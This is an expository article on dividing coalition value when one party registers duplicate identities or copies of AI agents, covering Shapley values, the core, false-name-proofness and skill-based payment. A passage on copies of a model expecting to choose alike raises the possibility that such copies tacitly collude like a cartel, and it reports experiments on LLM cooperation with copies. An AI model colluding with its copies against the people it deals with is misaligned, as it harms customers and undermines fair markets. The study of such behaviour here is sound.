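# Duplicate agents and false identities in dividing a coalition's value

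## Dividing joint value, and four ways one party can appear twice

Cooperative game theory studies how players who produce something together can divide what it is worth. Its basic model, the coalitional game, consists of a list of players and the value that each possible group of them could produce. A division rule uses this information to set a payment for each player. Economists have applied such rules to the gains from trade, and political scientists have applied them to voting blocs that share power in a parliament. More recently, machine-learning researchers have used them too. Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2022), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, give the example of hospitals that pool their medical images to train one model.

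All these uses depend on somebody knowing who the players are. That is easy in a parliament, but on the internet one person can register under several names, and someone who runs an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks with little supervision) can start another copy in moments. The extra entry may be only a name, or it may do as much work as the first. The classical theory leaves open whether such an entry should count as a separate player.

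### Players, groups and two ways of dividing

Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, sets out the standard model. There is a finite set $N$ of players, and any non-empty subset of $N$ is a coalition. The *characteristic function* $v$ assigns each coalition $S$ a number $v(S)$, the value that $S$ can produce on its own. For simplicity, the usual version assumes that players can transfer value to one another one for one, like money, and that outsiders cannot change what a coalition can produce.

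Most of what follows uses one small example. A translates manuals and B prints them. A customer pays 1 for a printed translation and nothing for either part alone, so $v(A)=0$, $v(B)=0$ and $v(A,B)=1$.

A player's *marginal contribution* to a group is the amount by which the group's value rises when that player joins. A adds 0 when joining an empty group and 1 when joining B, and the same holds for B joining A. If each claimed the full 1 they add to the other, together they would claim 2 for a job worth 1.

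The *Shapley value* gets round this by averaging. Imagine the players arriving one at a time, each receiving the marginal contribution they make on arrival, and take the average over all the orders in which they could arrive. Here there are two orders. If A comes first, A adds 0 and B adds 1; if B comes first, B adds 0 and A adds 1. Each of them averages 1/2. With $n$ players the formula is

$$\mathrm{Sh}_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}}\big[v(P_i\cup\{i\})-v(P_i)\big],$$

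where $P_i$ is the set of players who arrive before $i$.

Lloyd Shapley published the averaging rule in 1953 in *A value for n-person games*, which Cambridge University Press reissued online in 2009. The paper starts from the idea that people should be able to put a value on any prospect, including having to play a game. Shapley derived the rule from four conditions, which Serrano lists, rather than from the idea that averaging over arrival orders is fair. The payments add up to the whole value. Two players who add the same amount to every group receive the same payment. A player who adds nothing to any group receives nothing. The payments for two games taken together are the sum of the payments for each. Shapley proved that the averaging rule is the only rule that meets all four conditions.

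An example from Serrano illustrates the condition about players who add nothing. A parliament has 100 seats and needs 51 votes to pass a law. One bloc holds 90 seats and five small blocs hold 2 each. A small bloc never turns a losing group into a winning one, so it is a *null player* (Serrano writes "dummy") and its Shapley value is zero.

A division is in the *core* if it pays out exactly the value of the full group and gives every smaller group at least what it could produce alone, so that no group gains by leaving. Neither the translator nor the printer can earn anything alone, so any division of the 1 into two non-negative parts is in the core, including the one that gives A everything. In other games the core is empty. This happens if the parliament is changed to have one bloc with 35 seats and five with 13 each. If the five smaller blocs share the prize at 1/5 each, the large bloc can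 offer two of them 1/3 each, keep 1/3, and win with 61 votes. Every other division also leaves some group able to do better on its own. The Shapley value still exists. The large bloc swings the result only when it arrives third or fourth of six, which happens a third of the time, so it receives 1/3 and the others 2/15 each.

Serrano treats the core as a prediction of the outcome of free bargaining and the Shapley value as a proposal about fairness, while granting that this may oversimplify. The difference matters in practice for duplicates because the Shapley value depends on what each listed name adds, while the core depends on which names could leave together.

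### Where the list of players comes from

Both calculations start from a list of participants that somebody has already drawn up. In an open system, which anybody can join without proving who they are, the participants draw up the list themselves. A *party* is whoever finally receives the payments, and an *owner* is a party that controls AI agents. An *identity*, or name, is one entry on the list that the division rule takes as its input. One party may have several identities.

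Conitzer and Yokoo (2010), in *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations*, point out that it is easy to use several identities on the web, where many services require only a working e-mail address. The service can observe the addresses and what arrives through them, but not the people using them. They call a rule *false-name-proof* if no participant ever benefits from using more than one identifier.

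Suppose A, the translator, enters a coalitional game as two identities, A1 and A2. Before we can ask who benefits, we need to know the value of groups such as A1 and B together. The old table has no row for that group, and we can't calculate one from the existing rows because the value depends on what A has put under each name. Changing the list of agents therefore requires a new table, and filling it in requires knowledge about the world that the old table doesn't contain. *Coalitional Games in Open Anonymous Environments* (Yokoo, Conitzer and colleagues, 2005) makes this point about the characteristic function, and for this reason defines it over skills instead of agents.

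Theories of market design have the same gap. They traditionally treat each reported identity as a separate strategic agent, as Nag (2025) observes in *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges*. ("Sybil" is the computer-security term for one participant posing as many.) Nag studied a procedure for trading bundles of goods that guarantees, roughly, that nobody has good reason to envy another participant's bundle. This fairness guarantee can hold between every pair of identities and still fail between the people who control them.

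One person can have many AI agents. Moltbook is a social network whose accounts belong to AI agents. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), security researchers found more than 1.5 million agents on it but could establish only around 17,000 human principals, or about 88 agents per person. The report treats this as some evidence of fabricated identities. That may be right, but the ratio alone isn't enough to show it, because a person's 88 agents might be idle accounts or programs that each have a task.

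A person who registers twice is still only one worker. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) describes registration schemes that use biometrics or social connections to tie each human to a single account. It argues that neither method carries over to AI agents, because they have no body to check and an operator can duplicate their capabilities at almost no cost, although running the duplicate still takes computing power. A second registration may therefore add a second worker, which a theory of false names developed for human participants would not necessarily account for.

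### Four things A could add

Suppose A has been taking part as a single identity, A1, and now adds a second, A2, while B stays the same. We can distinguish four cases.

In the case of an *empty name*, A opens another account with no program or resource behind it. A1 still does all the translating.

A *split* divides what A already had. Suppose A's service has always had two steps, translating the text and checking the technical terms, and the customer rejects an unchecked manual. A now enters the translating program as A1 and the checking program as A2. A contributes nothing new, but B now needs both A1 and A2 where it used to need only A. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (2014) studies a voting version of this, in which a player shares its voting weight with a "fake" agent. The total weight stays the same, but the player's measured power may change.

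With a *redundant copy*, A starts another instance of the whole translation service and enters it under a separate name. Either instance can translate the one manual, and a second translation is worth nothing. In their work on payments for data, Han and colleagues define a replica as worth exactly as much as the original to a group that has neither the original nor another replica, and nothing to any other group. They state this as an assumption, which is reasonable for datasets because a model seldom learns much from training on the same file twice.

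A *productive copy* can be the same program, but in this case another manual is waiting that A1 never had time for and that B has the capacity to print. Running both instances earns the group an extra $d > 0$.

The values of all seven groups are then as follows.

| Group | Empty name | Split | Redundant copy | Productive copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
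| A1, A2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A1, B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A2, B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A1, A2, B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 + *d* |

The top four rows are all zeros because nothing sells without a printer and a printer alone has nothing to print. The cases differ only in the bottom three rows.

Whether a copy is redundant or productive therefore depends on the job. Even with only one manual to translate, a spare copy can be productive if the original sometimes breaks down. Suppose the translation program crashes one time in ten, so that A1 and B together are worth 0.9 on average. If the two instances crash independently, adding A2 raises this to 0.99, because the customer goes without a translation only when both crash.

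Adding nothing to the whole group is also easy to confuse with adding nothing to any group. Removing A2 from the full group of three leaves the value at 1, whether A2 is an empty name or a redundant copy. But if the group is only A2 and B, its value is 0 when A2 is an empty name and 1 when A2 is a copy. The empty name adds nothing to *any* group, so it is a null player, like the two-seat blocs in the parliament, and Shapley's condition about players who add nothing fixes its payment at zero. The condition does not apply to the copy, which adds nothing to the *whole* group but does add value when it joins B without A1.

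Some rules can't reflect this difference. Han and colleagues describe one, called leave-one-out, that depends only on how much the full group's value falls when a given player leaves. The Shapley value does reflect the difference, because in some arrival orders the copy joins B before the original does.

A player that adds nothing to the whole group isn't necessarily useless. Once the redundant copy is in place, A1 adds nothing in the last step because the copy can already do the translation, and the same is true of the copy. The group loses nothing if one of them is removed, but it can't do the job if both are. Reading a zero in the last step as "no contribution" would therefore credit neither of them with the translation, even though the printer can't translate.

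In the split, by contrast, removing A2 lowers the full group's value from 1 to 0, so A2's marginal contribution to that group is as large as it could be, even though A has added nothing new. Seeing this requires comparing the new table with the old one, which shows that A and B could produce 1 before the split and can still produce 1 after it.

That comparison requires knowing what A had before, which the new table doesn't show. Suppose A had always owned two translation programs, either of which was good enough on its own, and had run both under one name. Entering them under two names is a split by definition, because A has created nothing. But the resulting values match the redundant-copy column in every row.

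### Extra work and separate decisions

Calling a second identity a "duplicate" tends to settle two questions at once, whether it adds work and whether it decides for itself. It adds work if the full group produces more with both identities than it could with the first alone. It decides for itself if it can join a group, refuse to join or leave on its own account, and keep what it earns. The two properties are independent, so there are four combinations.

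| | Does not decide for itself | Decides for itself |
|---|---|---|
| **Adds no work** | A second account | An independent rival with the same data |
| **Adds work** | A second worker under the same owner | An independent worker |

All four of A's additions belong in the left-hand column, because A controls A2 in each. The empty name, the split and the redundant copy go in the upper cell with the second account. The productive copy belongs with the second worker, because A has one more translator on the job and collects one more translator's earnings.

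The right-hand column contains no false identities. An independent worker is another translator with their own business, and any theory would count them as a player. The rival with the same data is harder to classify. Suppose two firms have each bought the same customer file, and a third can turn such a file into a forecast worth 1. One file is enough, so the table is the same as for the redundant copy. But neither firm is using a false identity, and each could sell to the forecaster without asking the other. Han and colleagues recognize that redundancy can have a benign source as well as a malicious one.

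Here "the same data" must mean the same records, not just records that agree. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) makes this distinction for reports from AI agents, because identical reports may come from independent observations, and reports that look quite different may be reworkings of a single one. Two laboratories that separately measure the same boiling point have more evidence together than either has alone. If one copied the other's notebook, the copy adds no evidence, though the published figures can look the same in both cases.

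Whether A1 and A2 make separate decisions matters most for the core. In the redundant-copy column, A2 and B are together worth 1, so on paper they could leave together and A1 would get nothing. This is a real threat if A2 is a rival firm, but if A2 belongs to A, B would need A's cooperation to act against A. The characteristic function is the same in both cases because it specifies what groups can produce but not who controls their members.

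It can be hard to say where one AI decision-maker stops and the next begins. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household assistant that starts seventeen copies of itself to speed up the internet connection, and ask whether that makes one agent or eighteen. Writing about legal liability, they propose two kinds of answer. "Thin" identity ties each action to the human behind it, which comes close to identifying the party in the sense used above. "Thick" identity sorts AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals of their own. They also argue that AI agents already make countless decisions that no human reviews. That seems true, but it is a weaker kind of independence than a coalitional game needs. A copy can choose how to do a task and still have no say over which group it works for or where the money goes.

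It may also be a design choice. Conitzer (2019), in *Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence*, notes that economic theory usually takes each agent's identity as given, apart from occasional discussion of whether a household is one agent or several. Whoever builds an AI system has to decide where one agent ends and another begins, and can decide differently for different purposes. A fleet of self-driving cars might pool all its data while each car puts its own passengers first, or it might keep the data separate and have every car act for the common good.

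There are at least four views of what should count as a player. The first is that every agent is a separate player, including copies. The second is that the players are the skills and resources participants bring, regardless of the names they use. The third, which is closer to company accounts, is that all the agents one owner controls are a single player. The fourth is that each distinct contribution is a player, so identities that supply the same thing share one payment for it.

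## The view that every agent is a player

On the first view, a player is anything that can join a group, refuse to join, or leave, even if a nearly identical agent is already a player. Much of the theory already assumes this. The core, for instance, makes sense only if the members of a group can leave. If A runs a translation program and a rival firm runs another instance of the same program, each firm can turn down the job. It would be odd to merge the two into one player just because they bought the same software.

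Equal pay is another argument for counting every agent as a player. Suppose two manuals need translating, two instances translate one each, and B prints both. The instances have done the same work, and Shapley's condition requires equal payment for players who add the same amount to every group. A rule that paid the copy less than the original would first have to identify the original, which may be impossible. Arbel and colleagues point out that copying an AI agent can mean copying only its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), or its standing instructions as well, or the whole conversation so far. Afterwards, it can be unclear which agent is the original.

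The rule's greatest practical attraction is probably that it needs only the list of names and the characteristic function, so nobody has to find out who owns which agent. That is the hardest fact to establish in an open system, where Yokoo and colleagues consider manipulation through false names "virtually impossible to detect."

The Shapley value and the core count every name as a player, but neither rewards an agent for registering empty names. Equal division per head does. Sharing 1 equally among A1, A2 and B gives A 2/3 even if A2 is an empty name. An empty name is a null player, so its Shapley value is 0. Everyone else adds the same amount whether or not the empty name has already arrived, so their Shapley values don't change either.

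For the core, let $e$ be the empty name and write $x_i$ for the payment to player $i$. The others can produce the full value without $e$, so in any core division they must together receive at least that much:

$$\sum_{i\neq e}x_i\;\ge\; v(N\setminus\{e\})=v(N)=\sum_{i}x_i .$$

This leaves at most 0 for $e$. Since $e$ can produce 0 alone, it must also receive at least 0, so its payment is exactly 0.

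### How a split raises a party's pay

The protection ends once the extra name contributes something of its own. In Yokoo and colleagues' example, a job requires three skills, $a$, $b$ and $c$. It is worth 1 to a group that has all three and 0 to any other group. Agent 1 has skill $a$, and agent 2 has $b$ and $c$. As with the translator and the printer, the Shapley value gives each agent 1/2.

Now agent 2 enters under two names, one with skill $b$ and the other with skill $c$. The last of the three names to arrive adds 1, and each name is last in two of the six orders, so each receives 1/3. Agent 2 now receives 2/3 in total for the same skills that earned it 1/2 before. In the translation example, this corresponds to A entering its translating program and its checking program separately. B does the same printing as before, but its share drops from 1/2 to 1/3. The condition about players who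 add nothing doesn't protect B, because the job needs both of A's programs.

The core allows this gain but doesn't guarantee it. Any division of the 1 into non-negative parts is in the core both before and after the split, so A could have held 2/3 all along. But Yokoo and colleagues show that the split does raise A's share under a narrower version, the *least core*. In these games, the least core selects the divisions that leave every smaller group as far as possible above what it could earn alone. Each name gets 1/2 when there are two names and 1/3 when there are three, so A's total rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

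Yokoo and colleagues then prove that no cleverer formula will solve the problem. No division rule can satisfy all three of these conditions:

1. Agents who add the same amount to every group receive the same payment.
2. The payments add up to the whole value.
3. The rule is false-name-proof.

The proof uses only the two games above. Any rule that satisfies the first two conditions must pay the two agents in the first game equally, because exchanging them changes nothing. Since the rule pays out everything, each gets 1/2. By the same reasoning, each agent in the three-agent game gets 1/3. The agent with skills $b$ and $c$ can turn the first game into the second by using two names, which raises its total payment from 1/2 to 2/3, so the rule is not false-name-proof. The argument doesn't depend on arrival orders, so replacing the Shapley value with another way of averaging doesn't help.

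One option is to give up the condition that the payments use up the whole value. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, examine the Banzhaf value, a relative of the Shapley value. It averages a player's marginal contribution over all the groups the others could form, weighting each group equally. With three indispensable names, each name adds 1 to only one of the four possible groups of the others, so it receives 1/4. A's two names together earn 1/2, the same as A earned before the split, but a quarter of the value now goes to nobody. Scaling the payments up to use the whole value returns them to 1/3 each, and A gains from the split again.

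A rule that gives up equal pay instead must treat A's names differently from B's, but it can't do this using only the characteristic function, where all three names look alike. The usual remedies use more information. Yokoo and colleagues pay for skills, company accounts group agents by owner, and Burnat and Davidson group contributions linked by outside evidence.

The gain can be much larger than a third. Burnat and Davidson give a general formula for $n$ players who are all indispensable, so that each receives $1/n$. If one of them splits into $k$ names and the group needs every one of those too, there are $n+k-1$ names with equal shares. The party that split has multiplied its pay by

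$$\frac{k/(n+k-1)}{1/n}=\frac{nk}{n+k-1}.$$

With $n=2$ and $k=2$, the factor is 4/3, and the party's share rises from 1/2 to 2/3. With $n=10$ and $k=2$, the factor is 20/11, and the share rises from 10% to about 18%. The factor is also 20/11 with $n=2$ and $k=10$, but there the share rises from 50% to about 91%. As $k$ grows, the share approaches the whole value.

Each further name adds less than the one before. When A and B start with one name each, A's second name gains it 1/6 of the job's value, the third 1/12 and the fourth 1/20. Burnat and Davidson note that any fixed cost per name therefore stops the splitting eventually, but this may not be soon enough. If a name costs 0.1 of the job's value, A still profits from adding a second name, though not a third. Preventing any split by A would take a fee of at least 1/6 of the job's value, which honest newcomers would also have to pay.

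All of this depends on A having an ability that splits into parts the group needs, each of them essential. Burnat and Davidson think this is natural in markets for training data, where one provider may own both halves of a set of paired translations. Software is probably even easier to split, since developers have a lot of freedom to choose where one program ends and the next begins. B can also retaliate by entering its typesetting and its press separately, which makes four names with 1/4 each and returns both parties to 1/2. The division then depends on how finely each side can split its work, which has little to do with fairness.

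### Whether copies of one AI decide separately

A defender of the view can reasonably reply that if the translating program and the checking program belonged to two independent businesses, 1/3 each would be the right answer, and nobody would call it manipulation, even though the characteristic function would be the same. A's 2/3 is objectionable because a single party decides for both names and collects both payments. The objection therefore concerns names that don't decide for themselves, and the view can survive it if copies of an AI do decide for themselves.

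Arbel and colleagues offer the fullest discussion of how to count agents. In their example, a household assistant and its copies might be one agent, because they start out identical, or eighteen, because each has its own task and memory. Thin identity would trace them all to the one household, whereas thick identity, they argue, has to follow the structure of the agents' goals.

They illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either of them misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty, so the law needs to treat them as two agents. But if both are satisfied as long as either one gets what she wants, punishing one leaves both content, and the law has to treat them as a single agent.

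The same test works for payments. If A1 and A2 both have instructions to earn money for A, neither has a reason to care which name receives it. If A2 is working for a different customer, it has a motive to leave with B at A1's expense, even if its weights are identical to A1's. The number of players would then depend on what the instances are trying to achieve and for whom, so knowing that they run the same software would not be enough to count them.

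Goals are hard to observe, so Arbel and colleagues propose a legal structure that would lead AIs to sort themselves by goal. An *algorithmic corporation*, or A-corp, would be owned by identifiable humans but run by AIs. It could own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. Every action would need a secure digital certificate, which a managing AI could share in limited form with other AIs. Because a badly chosen partner could waste or steal the corporation's resources, the manager would have a strong incentive to share control only with AIs that have the same goals. A-corps whose managers chose badly would run out of money. Arbel and colleagues expect that, over time, each surviving A-corp would behave as one agent with coherent goals.

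An A-corp would make a better player than most copies do today, because it could refuse a job and keep its earnings. The sorting by goals is still a theoretical prediction about how AIs would respond to incentives, and sorting would not prevent splits. If A owned two A-corps, one for translating and one for checking, each could be perfectly coherent, and A would still collect 2/3. Detecting this split requires thin identity, which A-corps also provide because their human owners are on record.

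### Copies that expect to choose alike

Two copies of an agent may not be independent even if they have separate owners and separate earnings. In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) consider an AI that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy or near-copy of itself, perhaps because two people have each set one to act for them. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. A copy might reason that its opponent will probably make the same choice, and so it should cooperate.

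Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. It is sound under evidential decision theory, because each copy's choice is evidence about the other's, but not under causal decision theory, because one copy's cooperation doesn't cause the other to cooperate. The dispute matters for dividing value. If B asks two translators to undercut each other, ordinary rivals may bid the price down, but two copies that expect to give the same answer might both refuse to lower their price, as a cartel would, without communicating.

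In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) model this idea. Let $b$ be the probability that when one player switches actions, the other does too. Suppose each player gets 1 if both defect and 2 if both cooperate, while a lone cooperator gets 0. Starting from mutual defection, a player who switches to cooperation gets $2b$ on average, compared with 1 for continuing to defect, so switching is better if $b>1/2$. The model is standard game theory with independent players at $b=0$, while at $b=1$ the players are exact copies and choose whichever common action is best for all of them.

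Several groups have tested how language models behave in such situations. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had models play a 20-round public-goods game. In each round, a model received 10 points and chose how many to put into a common pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it evenly among the players. With two players, each contributed point returns only 0.8 to the contributor, so a selfish player gives nothing, but the pair earns most if both give everything. The experimenters told some models that they were playing "another AI agent" and others that they were playing themselves. They also instructed the models to favour the common good, their own score, or neither.

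In the first study GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3, with 100 games for each combination of instructions, so the statement that a model was playing itself was false. When both players had selfish instructions, this statement raised average contributions by between 2.0 and 3.3 points, depending on the model. When both had instructions to favour the common good, it lowered them by between 0.4 and 2.8 points. Long and Teplica then reworded the instructions, stopped reminding the models whom they were playing, and no longer asked for reasons. The changes among selfish players shrank to less than 0.7 points, and for Llama 4 and Qwen3 they reversed direction. Because the effect was so sensitive to wording, it is weak evidence that the models have any settled attitude towards copies.

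Only the third study used real copies, in groups of four. Claude Sonnet 4, when instructed to favour the common good, gave up to 2.5 points more if told it was playing copies of itself. With neutral instructions, Llama 4's contributions fell towards zero whether or not it was told. Four instances acting as one party would have given everything, because each contributed point became 1.6 points for the group. Only 7 of the 12 comparisons in this study were statistically significant, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier.

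Later work suggests that the name matters less than what a model infers from it. Cuhel, Za and Panos, in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven models and found that the models cooperated as much with a stranger as with a copy when the other's decisions matched their own.

Kundu and colleagues gave nine models a score from 0% to 100% for how similarly the other player reasons, and collected ten decisions at each level. With no mention of similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six of the nine always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected even at 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at a score of 80%, in 70% of its decisions, and went back to defecting at higher scores.

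In their written reasoning, the models mostly justified cooperation as the best way to maximise their own points, and seldom mentioned the total for both players. A separate player would reason this way if it expected its partner to think as it does, so this is some evidence against treating the pair as one party. But each model had instructions to maximise its own points. Copies working for one owner would normally share an objective, and the experiment didn't test that case.

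Some of the cooperation also had no good basis, since Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to scores that supposedly came from comparing random coin tosses. Cooperation fell when the game had more than two players, which weakens the case for expecting a large group of copies to act as one.

In *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) report a stronger tendency. Their agents planned ahead and consistently settled into stable cooperation in simple social dilemmas. The researchers' explanation, which is close to the evidential argument, is that an agent uncertain about its own decision process treats its deliberation as evidence about a similar partner.

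Acting as one party takes more than choosing alike, because a party often has to give its members different tasks. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with real copies that knew they were playing the same model, could not communicate, and played only once. A pair scored 0 if it matched the standard prediction for independent players, 1 if it achieved the best joint result, and below 0 if it did worse than the prediction. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1.00 in five of seven types of two-player game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1.00 in four types, but only between 0.47 and 0.60 in the other three, which included the Prisoner's Dilemma.

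The other eleven models were small and had downloadable weights. Many did well when both players had to pick the same action, but several scored below −0.5 when they had to pick different ones. If A gave two such copies two manuals without assigning them, both might translate the same one. In teams with three possible actions, almost all of these models scored below the standard prediction in nearly every type of game. Sinishaw and colleagues left the two strongest models out of the team games because of cost, so larger groups of frontier models might do better. A's copies would also do better if A told each of them which manual to translate, but then A would be making the decision.

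Two instances of the same model can be rivals with different owners or two parts of A's business, and the list contains two names either way. A copy that can turn down work and keep what it earns has a good claim to count as a separate player, however similar it is to the original. A separate name is no evidence that a copy can do either, since A can register a name for a copy that does only what A tells it.

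## The view that skills and resources should be counted

On the second view, the players are the skills and resources that participants bring to the job, because opening a second account gives an agent no new ability. Accounts only show where to send the money, so an account with no skills or resources declared under it receives nothing.

### Paying for skills instead of names

Yokoo and colleagues begin with the set $T$ of all skills that anyone might have, counting resources such as machines as skills. The characteristic function gives a value $v(S)$ to each set $S$ of skills, and the value of a group of agents is the value of its members' combined skills. The *mechanism designer*, who divides the value, knows $T$ and $v$ in advance, but not how many agents will take part or which skills each one has. The agents declare their skills, and the designer calculates the payments from the declarations.

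An agent can hide some of its skills or divide them among several names, and several agents can pool their skills under one name. Yokoo and colleagues assume that no agent can claim a skill it lacks, because the lie would be discovered once the work began. They prove that more elaborate schemes are combinations of hiding, dividing and pooling, as long as nobody enters the same skill twice.

Splitting can raise A's share from 1/2 to 2/3 when the job needs both of A's programs. Pooling helps when the skills are substitutes. Suppose a manual needs a printer and a translator, and either of two rival translators could do the translation alone. The printer adds 1 unless it arrives first, so its Shapley value is 2/3, and each translator's is 1/6. If the translators register as a single agent, both agents are indispensable and get 1/2 each, so the translators' combined share rises from 1/3 to 1/2.

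Under the core, the translators have an even stronger reason to pool. While they compete, the only division in the core gives the printer everything, because if either translator received anything, the printer and the other translator could leave and keep that amount for themselves. After the translators pool, the least core gives them 1/2 between them.

Yokoo and colleagues remove both gains by treating each declared skill as an imaginary player. The designer calculates a payment for every skill and pays each agent the total for the skills it declared. Since the calculation doesn't use the agents' names, regrouping the same skills under different names can't change anyone's total. The method works with the Shapley value, the least core or any other division rule.

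The same idea appears more recently in work on paying for training data. In *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) study rules that treat each provider's whole dataset as one player. They show that if the benefit of extra data falls quickly at first and then levels off, a provider can gain on average by dividing its data among subsidiaries, which they call a "shell company attack". To prevent this, they calculate a Shapley value for every data point and add up the values of each provider's points. They prove that this is the only rule that meets group versions of Shapley's four conditions and a fifth, that a group's payment must not depend on how the others divide themselves.

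Under this rule, participants can no longer choose how finely to divide the work, but the designer still has to, without guidance from the theory. In the translation example, if the job needs translating, checking and printing, each skill gets 1/3, so A receives 2/3 for translating and checking, even under a single name. The rule stops A from gaining by splitting because it already pays A as if it had split. If the designer had listed translating and checking as one skill, A would receive 1/2. The single record is a fairly natural unit for training data, but software has no obvious equivalent.

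Yokoo and colleagues also consider keeping the ordinary Shapley value and relying on profitable splits being hard to find. They prove that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, which computer scientists generally take to mean that no fast method works for every game. This is weak protection because many profitable splits are easy to find. For example, A only had to notice that the customer wants both the translation and the check.

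### When hiding a skill pays

Paying for skills directly still gives agents a reason to hide them. Suppose A owns two interchangeable translation programs, $t_1$ and $t_2$, B owns the press $p$, and there is one manual. This has the same structure as an example from Yokoo and colleagues. The Shapley values are 2/3 for the press and 1/6 for each program, so A earns 1/3. If A declares only $t_1$, the press and that program are both indispensable, so A earns 1/2.

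A does better by hiding its spare program because the rule treats A's two programs as competitors. Each lowers what the other adds, even though A collects both payments.

A can sometimes earn more by hiding its second program even when that program is productive. Suppose the program lets the group earn an extra $d$ from another manual. The press adds 0, 1 or $1+d$, depending on whether it arrives first, second or third, so its Shapley value is $(2+d)/3$, which leaves $(1+2d)/3$ for A's two programs. If the second manual is worth as much as the first, so that $d=1$, A earns 1, twice as much as it would with one program. The skill view handles this case well because it counts the copy as a further unit of skill, and A needs no second name to be paid for it. But if $d$ is less than 1/4, A earns more by declaring a single program. At $d=0.2$, A earns about 0.47 by declaring both programs and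 0.5 by declaring one, but if it declares only one, the second manual goes untranslated.

### The anonymity-proof core

To deal with hiding as well, Yokoo and colleagues look for a rule that meets six conditions:

1. An agent's pay depends on its skills and on how the other skills are distributed, not on anyone's name.
2. Every group receives at least what its skills could produce alone.
3. The payments add up to the whole value.
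4. No agent gains by hiding skills.
5. No agent gains by dividing its skills among several names.
6. No group of agents gains by pooling its skills under one name.

These conditions must hold for every set of skills that agents might declare, because the designer fixes the rule before knowing who will take part. By the fifth and sixth conditions, the agents other than A must receive the same total whether they appear under one name or many. Since the rule pays out the whole value, A's pay can't depend on how the others group themselves either. Yokoo and colleagues use this to show that, for every set of declared skills, the rule must choose a core division among the skills and pay each agent the sum for its own. These choices must also ensure that no agent gains by hiding skills. They call the collection of such rules the *anonymity-proof core*.

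Ohta, Conitzer and colleagues (2008), in *Anonymity-proof Shapley Value*, propose a rule that is easier to calculate. It finds each skill's Shapley value $\mathrm{Sh}(s,T)$ as if every possible skill were present, and then divides the value of the skills $S$ that agents actually declare in proportion to these numbers:

$$\pi(s,S)=v(S)\,\frac{\mathrm{Sh}(s,T)}{\sum_{r\in S}\mathrm{Sh}(r,T)}.$$

This rule always exists, and no agent gains from any of the three manipulations. It does not guarantee that every group receives what it could produce alone, and it can pay for a skill that adds nothing to the skills present if that skill would be useful alongside an absent one.

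### What happens when skills can be copied

Yokoo and colleagues assume that every skill is unique. They say in a footnote that this only simplifies the notation, because two identical skills can have different labels, as $t_1$ and $t_2$ do above. In another footnote, they leave the case of agents who declare several copies of one skill to future work. In their model, an agent can hide, divide or pool the skills it has, but it can't add to them, even by copying one. Ohta and colleagues keep the assumption of unique skills.

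With software, an owner can easily add skills and resources, so the set $T$ has to include every copy that anybody might make. This has some awkward consequences. The calculations below follow from the definitions, although neither paper includes them.

Take the press $p$, the programs $t_1$ and $t_2$, and one manual. When all three skills are present, the only core division gives the press 1 and the programs nothing, so a party that owns both programs receives 0. The fourth condition requires that this party can't get more than 0 by declaring $t_1$ alone. But the designer can't distinguish a party that is hiding $t_2$ from one that never had it, so the rule must pay 0 for $t_1$ whenever only $t_1$ and $p$ are declared. Because $t_2$ might exist, the press receives the full 1 even if nobody owns $t_2$ and the job can't go ahead without $t_1$.

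Yokoo and colleagues give an example of a rule in the anonymity-proof core that gives everything to the skill that has no substitute. The calculation shows that no other rule is in that core for this game. If the press is the only thing nobody can copy, its owner collects the whole value, however much work went into the translation program.

The result is less extreme when a second program would add some value $d$. Each program can then receive at most $d$ in the core when both are present, so the fourth condition limits a single program to at most $2d$. If each program crashes one time in ten, a second one raises the value from 0.9 to 0.99. A translator working alone can then receive at most 0.18 of the 0.9, because somebody might have a backup.

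Similar results occur in models of production from pooled resources. *Avoiding unfairness of Owen allocations in linear production processes* shows that rules confined to the core may pay nothing to a participant whose resources are needed for the best production plan. The paper therefore allows divisions outside the core. The anonymity-proof core can be even harsher, since a resource that nobody has may reduce the payment to zero.

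Now suppose that presses can be copied too. There are two possible programs, $t_1$ and $t_2$, and two possible presses, $p_1$ and $p_2$. Each job needs one of each, and the value of a set of skills is the number of complete pairs in it. Consider what happens when one program meets one press. If the program's owner had a second program, there would be two programs for one press, and the core would give the programs nothing. Hiding the second program must not pay, so a single program facing a single press also gets nothing. The same argument with two presses and one program shows that the press gets nothing. Writing $\pi(X\mid Y)$ for the pay of a party with skills $X$ when the others have skills $Y$, we have

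$$\pi(t_1\mid p_1)\le\pi(t_1,t_2\mid p_1)=0,\qquad \pi(p_1\mid t_1)\le\pi(p_1,p_2\mid t_1)=0.$$

But the two must share 1, so no rule can meet all six conditions.

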